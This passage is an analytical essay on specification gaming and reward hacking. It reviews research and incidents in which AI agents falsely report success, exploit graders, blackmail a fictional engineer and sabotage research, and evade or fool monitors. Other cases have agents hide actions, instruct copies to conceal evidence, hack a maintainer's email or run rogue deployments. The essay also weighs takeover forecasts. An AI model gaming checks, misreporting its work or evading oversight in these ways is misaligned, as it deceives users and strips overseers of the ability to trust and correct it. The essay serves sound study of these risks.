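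The problem also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined transcripts of people using coding agents for real work. It found high rates of agents lying about having succeeded and of agents weakening the monitoring or review of their work. In nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Customers who receive a false report of success have not got what they meant, even if the agent understood their request.

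### Explaining why instead of listing rules

Developers can also try to change what a model tends to do across all requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long document that describes how they should behave. An earlier version concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which relies more on judgement. The new version details the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, explains the reasons for them, and keeps firm rules for only some especially serious cases.

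Reasons can cover situations that no list of rules mentions. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent not to delete tests. An agent that copies the expected answers into a table, as one did when asked for a C compiler, still obeys this rule. If the developer explains that the tests exist to find out whether the program works, that explanation also counts against the table, rewriting the grader, and tricks nobody has thought of yet. But the explanation helps only if the model acts on it, and the people who train models have to find a way to make that happen.

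*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing so. The researchers wanted to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In two others, the model is tempted to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases.

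Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar situations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples by asking a model to think carefully about its ethical obligations, and removed that request from the text before training. The assistant's actions were the same as before, but its answers now discussed why they were right. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.

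Training on examples of advice worked as well with much less text. In these examples, a user facing a dilemma asks for help, and the assistant, which isn't in danger itself and takes no action, gives a thoughtful reply in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so the quality of the reasons seems to have mattered a great deal.

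Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on one large set of these texts reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. They think the models had been treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs often do in science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In a related experiment summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, models generalized better from alignment training when they had first been taught the content of their specification.

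This is good evidence that explanation can work in situations the training did not include. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that direct practice on dilemmas like those in the test greatly improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had practised on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

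Lindsey's assessment in December 2026 is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* describes the methods that worked best on a few measures, while Lindsey describes how such training tends to go. Together they suggest that explaining the reasons works better than giving examples alone, but that nobody can yet rely on the training to generalize.

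The evidence is even thinner for specification gaming. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training environments that encourage it. They think developers will also need to make sure the rewards are consistent with the constitution. If a model reads that tests should reveal whether a program works, but is rewarded whenever the tests pass, every successful exploit during training counteracts what it read.

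Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment with this kind of training, in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A more successful remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model then learned to exploit the reward while following its instructions, instead of learning to ignore them. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later experiments revealed gaps in the remedy.

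Inoculation prompting changes the instruction to fit the flawed reward, but doesn't improve the reward itself. Developers can use the exploits that turn up to find the reward's faults, but they still have to fix those faults.

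## The argument from simple cases to advanced systems, premise by premise

People who collect cases like the CoastRunners boat usually mean them as a warning about more advanced AI. The step from the boat to the warning takes five premises:

1. Competent designers often misspecify even simple tasks.
2. The causes are not peculiar to toy settings.
3. Harder tasks in richer settings leave more gaps between the specification and the intended outcome.
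4. Stronger systems find more of these gaps.
5. People will fail to find and repair some of the gaps before they do serious harm.

The conclusion is that advanced systems will fail in this way, with serious results.

The fifth premise almost contains the conclusion, and the first four are mainly reasons to believe the fifth. Someone can accept the first four and still expect no disaster if they think people will fix the gaps in time. One missed gap with terrible consequences would make the conclusion true even if designers specified most simple tasks well.

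### How often designers get simple tasks wrong

The usual evidence for the first premise is Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It collects only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often tasks go wrong. Its 60 or so cases would mean a failure rate of one in ten if they came from 600 tasks, but one in a thousand if they came from 60,000. Lehman and colleagues describe their own collection as a "greatest hits", so it is selective too.

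One case proves that a mistake is possible, and 60 cases show which mistakes recur. But showing that mistakes happen often requires counting the tasks that went well too. Two small counts are discouraging. About half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a wrong reward for a tiny grid task, and a crash scored higher than staying parked under seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test.

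*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives a much larger count, from an audit of 1,860 coding-agent tasks in five collections. The researchers told three leading models to pass each task's automatic checks without doing the work, and did not let them read the checking programs. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 per cent. Another language model decided which passes were shortcuts, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 of the tasks by hand.

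Not all of these tasks are simple, and the models were instructed to cheat. Three strong models failed to break the other 78 per cent of tasks, though those tasks may have flaws that all three missed.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that did this. The share is probably much lower among ordinary tasks, because a task whose tests reject correct solutions will look hard.

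### A flaw that models did not learn to use

A flawed specification causes no trouble if the system never finds the flaw. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking on purpose and largely failed. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a checking program with one known weakness, and a description with a hint from which a model could work out the exploit. A second, secure checker showed whether a solution actually solved the problem.

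They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the weak checker had missed.

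This is good evidence against the idea that any flaw in a reward will soon dominate training. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. In a later experiment, EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, used such exploits in two of around 10,000 attempts near the start of training. At that rate, if a training run compared eight attempts at each problem, only about one problem in 600 would produce an exploit to reinforce.

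Other models learn to cheat much more readily. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b on 371 examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 types of exploit not in the examples. Both models found about 35 per cent of the exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b used about 25 per cent and Qwen used fewer than 5 per cent. EleutherAI's later experiment again used examples instead of reinforcement learning, so it did not retest the negative result.

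Two other groups did get models to learn exploits by reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on hackable tasks raised GPT-OSS-20b's hack rate from 3 to 38 per cent on the contest puzzles in *ImpossibleBench*, which no honest program can pass. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily without being told that any existed. However, Yudelson and Ivanov had designed some of the tasks to be exploitable in many ways and ordered the tasks to encourage exploration.

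The first premise therefore holds if "often" means something like one task in five, though the rate varies widely between kinds of task. Whether a system misbehaves also depends on the model and on how easily it comes across the flaw, so the share of systems that misbehave may not be one in five.

### Were the early cases just careless first drafts?

A sceptic about the second premise can point out that many of the famous failures were first attempts by researchers who had no reason to be careful, since nothing was at stake, and that they were often easy to fix. When Sims's creatures scored well by falling over, he let them settle before measuring their speed. Robots in the video game NERO learned to wiggle up vertical walls instead of walking round them, and the developers fixed the bug before the game came out.

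These mistakes look more careless now than they did at the time. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning of it. Stronger evidence that the mistakes weren't just careless is that some revised scoring rules failed too. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

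Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, needed even more attempts to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones. Some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to do those tasks only some of the time, so one that did such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed down each family line and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

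Care helps, but a second attempt can still fail. These were academic experiments, though, and a company with a product to sell might take more care. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) is a useful test case because the team trains Alibaba's commercial models. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories in its training tasks, since they could reveal the answer, and had cut network access where the work didn't require it. Even so, one version of Qwen-Turbo trained on such tasks passed 28.57 per cent of problems on three versions of SWE-bench while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix.

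Ofria's organisms also have a modern counterpart. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting. Unlike the organisms, which came to treat the test differently through blind selection, these models write out their guesses about it.

Some early cases have no modern equivalent. For example, free energy from coarse time steps occurs only in simulators. But tests that check too little and false assumptions about the surroundings also occur in commercial training, so the second premise is well supported for work on computers. There is much less evidence for work in the physical world.

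### Which harder tasks leave more gaps?

Hack rates rose with task difficulty in several experiments, but almost none of them varied only the number of requirements. There is more direct evidence that the task environment matters, since removing unneeded files and protecting the grader greatly reduced cheating on the same tasks.

The best counterexamples to the third premise are difficult tasks with exact checks, such as writing proofs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards from a program verifier, software that decides whether a proof about a piece of code is valid. On unseen problems from one collection, training raised the model's success rate from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. Even with an exact check, the researchers added an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

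The premise holds in a narrower form. Gaps increase with the number of requirements that nobody measures and routes that nobody blocks, but not with difficulty alone. This still covers much of the work that people want from advanced systems. The Qwen Team notes that a customer's request for a whole program describes what the program should do and leaves most of its construction open. The team adds that people often cannot state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it.

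### Which stronger systems find more gaps?

Optimizing a fixed, imperfect score more heavily tends to find more of the score's errors, but greater general capability has sometimes reduced cheating and sometimes increased it. The fourth premise is therefore much better supported as a claim about search and training than as a claim about intelligence.

Even heavy training on exploits does not necessarily produce a model that searches persistently for them. Yudelson and Ivanov tested their trained models in new environments and found that they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, the models could have found and exploited the file that set their reward, but they seldom looked for it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, not a general drive for reward.

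Small obstacles can also be enough to stop a model from looking up an answer. Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid a file containing the answer to a Wordle puzzle. Two of the five models they tested opened the file in every run when it was in plain view, but never when it was even slightly harder to find.

However, Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, and both models found one that did. A few such discoveries may matter more than the average hack rate, because one general exploit can undermine thousands of tasks.

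### Will people repair the gaps in time?

The strongest reason to doubt the conclusion is designers' record of fixing such failures. GenProg deleted answer files, and when its score included a limit on processor time, it produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that better scores or bans on certain behaviour eventually solved all of these problems. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published driving research, perhaps because the designers had caught them by trial and error. They did find a mild one, in which one team's racing cars took poor lines through bends because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

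Developers can now automate part of this work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a method in which one model looks for exploits, a second changes the checks to block them, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks, the method cut the success rate of attacks from 62 per cent to zero.

But the record of repairs is as selective as the list of failures, because people can only repair the flaws they have found. Two independent audits could give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 flaws appear in both. The second audit found half of the flaws the first found, so if it also found half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The audits found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, since some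 flaws are harder for everyone to find.

Known flaws can persist too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found four wrong solutions that passed the tests in a collection called Terminal-Bench 2, and the next version had fixed none of the flaws that let them pass.

### Is checking falling behind?

The Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is now harder than finding one, contrary to what people used to assume. Its argument is mainly about how hard the work is to check rather than how much of it there is, although it adds that expert review cannot scale. A good check would have to be cheap enough to use throughout training, cover what the user really wants, and hold up when a model tries to exploit it. Ordinary tests cover too little, a language model acting as judge can be exploited, and human experts are too expensive. The team concludes that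 no fixed reward will stay effective as models improve.

*VeriHarness* (2026) adds to this worry by noting that agents increasingly produce reports and spreadsheets whose correctness takes substantial work to assess. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds that some exploits are recognizable only to someone who knows what real progress on the task looks like. In one of its examples, an agent has to teach an image classifier new categories without making it forget old ones. The score did not distinguish between a classifier that had forgotten nothing and one that had learned nothing, and the latter scored as well as an established method.

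Yet the Qwen Team's own experiment is one of the best examples of successful repair. During training, a monitor examined every command, file and network request, and the model lost reward for using a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched new attempts for shortcuts the monitor didn't cover, and the team added those to the monitor. The table gives averages over the three versions of SWE-bench.

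| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell by about 8 percentage points, while passes without a detected shortcut rose by 20. The model seems to have learned to solve many of the problems honestly. However, the monitor that measured the cheating had also penalized it, so a model that had switched to shortcuts the monitor couldn't recognize would produce similar figures. This is a real possibility, because in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, models first trained to have a particular character still learned to cheat, and on one test the monitors caught fewer of their hacks than of the ordinary model's.

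Reading a model's reasoning for signs of intent may also miss the start of the problem. In EleutherAI's later experiment, the reasoning behind 62.5 per cent of exploits at one early point in training contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and this share later fell to 16.7 per cent. The exploits looked accidental at first and became deliberate later.

Large programs are harder to check than small repairs. The Qwen Team had AI evaluators compare up to four versions of the same program, using the original project's tests as the standard. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the highest-scoring version 70.4 per cent of the time. Its mistakes were usually small, and on average its choice passed only about 5 percentage points fewer tests than the best version. In earlier trials, a Qwen model used as the evaluator sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or excused failed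 tests. More detailed instructions improved its judgements up to a point, then made them worse.

So checks can keep up with new exploits for a while if people notice each one soon after it appears and keep rebuilding the checks. That gives less assurance than a check that works permanently.

### The case for changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a fixed, incomplete score eventually does harm, and they also worked out when revising the score can prevent that harm. In this version of their model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new score or switches it off. If the robot could do anything that raised its score, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in score. They therefore assume that the robot takes from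 unmeasured attributes only what it needs to increase measured ones.

Under this assumption, the person should always measure the attribute for which a small increase would currently add the most value per unit of resources used. In the content-recommendation example, where the limit applies to the sum of the squared attribute levels, this ratio is 1/(2*s*) for an attribute at level *s*.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and community well-being start at 7. The ratios are 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.07 for the second, so it makes sense to score revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, every ratio is 0.1, and the designers should stop. If they check too late and find revenue and engagement at 7 and the other two at 1, they should switch the score to diversity and well-being.

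Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of such revisions keeps improving outcomes if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react and does not hinder the revisions. Their set-up also assumes that the person can see how every attribute is doing. In the example, community well-being was extremely hard to measure, so the designers might fail to notice its decline or be unable to write the new score.

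All of these conditions can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. Nobody could have revised the task in time to prevent the break-in, because nobody knew it was happening.

That incident is enough to establish a modest form of the fifth premise, that some gaps survive until they harm people outside the laboratory, but not that the harm will be catastrophic. How much harm a missed gap can do depends on how fast the system acts, what it has access to and whether people can undo the damage, and the simple cases provide little evidence about any of these.

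### Where people part ways

Krakovna and colleagues accept most of the argument. They expect specification problems to become more challenging as systems improve, and they think designers are more likely to make false assumptions once a task is too complex to consider in every detail. They leave the fifth premise open. They think it is essential that researchers' ability to specify tasks keeps up with agents' ability to find new solutions, but they don't claim that it will fall behind.

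The Qwen Team is at least as pessimistic about the earlier premises, since it calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective. It is more hopeful about repair, and thinks that continually rebuilding the checks can keep training on course. But it aims to build better coding agents, for which an occasional missed exploit is tolerable. Someone worried about a single irreversible failure could accept all its results and still not be reassured.

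Yudelson and Ivanov's results bear on how serious the failures would be. They set out to test AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's worry that intensive reinforcement learning will give powerful models strong goals of the wrong kind. Their models came to cheat often but showed almost no sign of wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage or helping malicious users. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, by contrast, models that learned to cheat also became more deceptive. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the difference may come from the models, the tasks or what Anthropic had taught its models about exploits beforehand. They also acknowledge that their own training may have been too weak.

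Matthew Barnett disagrees with the second premise because he thinks language models usually follow instructions as the user meant them. He objects to the argument more than to its conclusion, since he doesn't claim that smarter systems will be easy to align. The five premises don't cover Yudkowsky's main worry, which is how to give a system a chosen goal at all, so even a complete specification would not reassure him.

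## What can be forecast, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Someone who predicts that an AI system will fail may mean only that it will game its specification in some way. They may also be predicting where the flaw is, what form the exploit will take, or how much harm it will do. People can predict some of these things much better than others.

The easiest question to answer is whether a system will game its specification, at least for a known model doing familiar work. Suppose a model has cheated in 1 per cent of its attempts at some kind of task, and a company runs 1,000 more. The chance that none of them involves cheating is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The company can safely forecast that some cheating will occur, but a forecast of how often would be more useful.

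Developers can partly predict where problems will occur. If an audit finds that models can get past the checks on some tasks, developers can expect problems in those tasks first. But an audit covers only what the auditors examined, and OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026 through a flaw the company didn't know about.

The general form of an exploit is often predictable because the same kinds recur. GenProg deleted a file of correct answers long before coding agents began copying from such files. The details are harder to predict, and a designer who expected copying might still not have expected a model to identify the test first. Rogero describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did this on the web-research test BrowseComp, then searched online for the answers and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

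Harm is the hardest to forecast, because the same exploit, occurring at the same rate, can be trivial or serious. An agent that falsely reports that a program works wastes a little time if the program was an exercise, but could injure patients if the program controls a drug pump.

### The forecasts of 2016 and 2020

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Four years later, Krakovna and colleagues predicted that specification problems would get harder as systems got better at satisfying a specification at the expense of the intended outcome. The second forecast could be right even if the first were wrong, since rarer exploits might still be harder to detect or prevent. Neither forecast specified a number, date or set of tasks, so scoring them takes some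 judgement.

The best evidence on the 2016 forecast comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It collected incidents from published documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and rated each one on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete the task or to appear to have completed it.

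Behaviour that people knew mostly from games and simulators in 2016 has since become routine in the best commercial systems, at least on hard tasks. Amodei and colleagues roughly predicted this spread. It is less clear that systems now cheat more often per attempt, because nobody measured a comparable rate in 2016 and cheating on the fixed puzzles in *EvilGenie* showed no significant trend over time.

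The 2020 forecast has done better. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
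|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat for a minute could see what had gone wrong. By 2026, the problem was surely "more challenging", because specification gaming had made it difficult for specialists to say how capable a model was.

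Krakovna and colleagues also gave a more extreme example, in which a very advanced system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. Events have only partly matched this example. Some models have rewritten their reward function in an experiment designed to lead them to do so, and OpenAI's agents took over a piece of the company's internal software. But in May 2026 METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

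### What the forecasts missed

The 2020 forecast barely covers systems that know people would object to what they are doing. In its closest example, a claw hovered in front of a ball and fooled the observer, but the system did not know anyone was watching. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR in 2026, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This kind of exploit is harder to fix than the boat's because the people who would fix it may never learn of it.

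One welcome surprise is that more capable models have sometimes cheated less, which you would not expect from a simple reading of either forecast. Another is that language models do much of their reasoning in ordinary words. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read it were likely to work. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But a monitor that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The advantage of being able to read a model's reasoning may be shrinking, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning out.

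The Frontier Risk Report also contains a forecast that is easier to score than the older ones, because it defines its terms and covers a short period. METR considered *rogue deployments*, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

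The attack on Hugging Face began less than two months later. It is the kind of activity METR had in mind, although the match isn't exact, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and a single incident doesn't prove a trend.

### An index of neglected qualities

Wang and Huang propose a way to predict where a model will cut corners before anyone deploys it. In their model, a designer gives each quality of the work an importance *w*, the score gives it a weight *r*, and λ again stands for how strongly the score drives the agent. Their *distortion index* is

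*D* = λ(*r*/*w*) + (1 − λ) for a quality that the score covers, and

*D* = 1 − λ for a quality that it doesn't.

Suppose that a chatbot's answers should be accurate, pleasant and frank about doubt, and that all three matter equally. Suppose also that λ is 0.5, that the score gives far too much weight to pleasantness and slightly too much to accuracy, and that nothing checks frankness. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the chatbot should ideally split its effort equally among the three, but it chooses the following split.

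| Quality | *r*/*w* | *D* | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 3 | 2 | 33% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Frankness about doubt | unchecked | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

The index ranks the three qualities correctly. Wang and Huang also claim that a checked quality with an index above 1 will get more effort than the designer would choose. Accuracy, with an index of 1.1, is a counterexample. It gets too little effort because pleasantness takes up so much of the limited supply of effort. The ranking is therefore safer to use than the individual values.

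A developer could estimate *r* by measuring how much the reward changes when one quality changes, and *w* by asking experts or users. To estimate λ, the developer would have to compare how the agent behaves with and without evaluation, which works only if the agent believes it isn't being evaluated in the second case.

Wang and Huang leave experimental tests for future work. They show that the index fits two known habits of language models, flattering users and writing overlong answers, but fitting a known habit is much easier than predicting a new one. A fair test would be to publish the ranking for a new reward model, train a language model with that reward model, and see which qualities suffered.

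Even if the test succeeded, the formula couldn't predict which unchecked quality will fail worst, because all of them have the same index. A quality that nobody listed has no index. For the sorting program that returned an empty list, the index would have flagged "keeps all the items" only if somebody had already thought of that requirement, and then they could have tested for it directly.

### Reasoning about the grader

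Another possible sign appears during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the grader and how to satisfy it. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles with exploitable tests. Before it cheated frequently, the model got better first at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at working out what the tests failed to check. Versions that scored high on these abilities, but did not yet cheat much, later cheated a lot.

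A drop in observed faults is harder to interpret than the appearance of new ones. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because a company that detects and reports cheating would probably also detect something worse. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

METR argues that the same drop in visible faults can have two causes, and that outsiders can't tell them apart by testing the finished model. Evidence could still bear on this argument, but outsiders would need to know how the developer achieved the drop. For instance, if the developer penalized models for what they wrote in their reasoning, the models may only have stopped writing it. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids doing this.

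Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. This finding has the same ambiguity, because the newer model may have detected tests less often or may have detected them without writing that down.

### Why a low rate may not stay low

Extrapolation works best when behaviour changes gradually, but specification gaming often changes abruptly. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops in the true reward as networks grew, and in Thaman's chained tasks cheating jumped at the first step whose result the agent couldn't check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its case for safety that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

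Wang and Huang suggest one reason to expect a sudden change. They conjecture, without a full proof, that an agent below some level of capability will put all its effort into the work, while an agent above that level will put some into making its work harder to evaluate. Suppose *e* units of effort spent on honest work raise an agent's score by √*e*, and each unit spent on confusing the grader adds 0.05. The gain from another unit of honest work, 1/(2√*e*), starts well above 0.05 and falls to 0.05 at *e* = 100. An agent with 20, 50 or 90 units to spend therefore never tries to confuse the grader, but an agent with 150 units spends 50 of them on it. Someone who tested only the first three agents would find no attempts to confuse the grader and have no evidence that the fourth would make any.

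The same thing can happen when the model stays the same and the tasks get harder. Imagine a model that never cheats on tasks it can solve honestly and cheats on half of the others. On a test where it can solve 98 per cent of the tasks, its hack rate is 1 per cent. On a harder test where it can solve only 40 per cent, its hack rate is 30 per cent. We might well see no cheating in 100 attempts at tasks from the easy test. We could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate on such tasks is below about 3 per cent, but we would have learned almost nothing about the rate on the hard test. Real models behave somewhat like this, since some that don't cheat on standard tasks do cheat on harder versions.

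One remedy is to test models on tasks they can't complete without cheating, but evaluators are running short of such tasks. In June 2026, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks.

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from human comparisons and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto in November 2026 that systems can become aware of a test and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test may not hold outside it, even for the same model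 on the same kind of task.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano's Toronto lectures were mainly about harm, and he began them by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die. He said it was hard to put a number on "high", but that the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development down, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

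He has also given estimates for a shorter period, putting the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he put the chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year at 1 in 3, if nothing slows progress (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover needs such a system, and the two estimates cover roughly the same period and conditions, they imply that such a system would have about a 30 per cent chance of taking over.

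Part of Christiano's case concerns specification gaming. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) describes the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request, and hacked a maintainer's email.

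The agent's deception is alarming, but it was trying to complete a challenge that somebody had set. An agent that deceives people to finish a task doesn't necessarily want power for its own sake. A takeover would require more, including much greater capability and the failure of every attempt to control the agent. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

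### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR reached a calmer conclusion a few weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models "low" as of July 2026. Anthropic had argued for that rating in August. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

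Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit most of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues based their judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

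Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe today, but it stops applying as models become more capable, and it isn't evidence of how they will behave then. The limits may already be loosening. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

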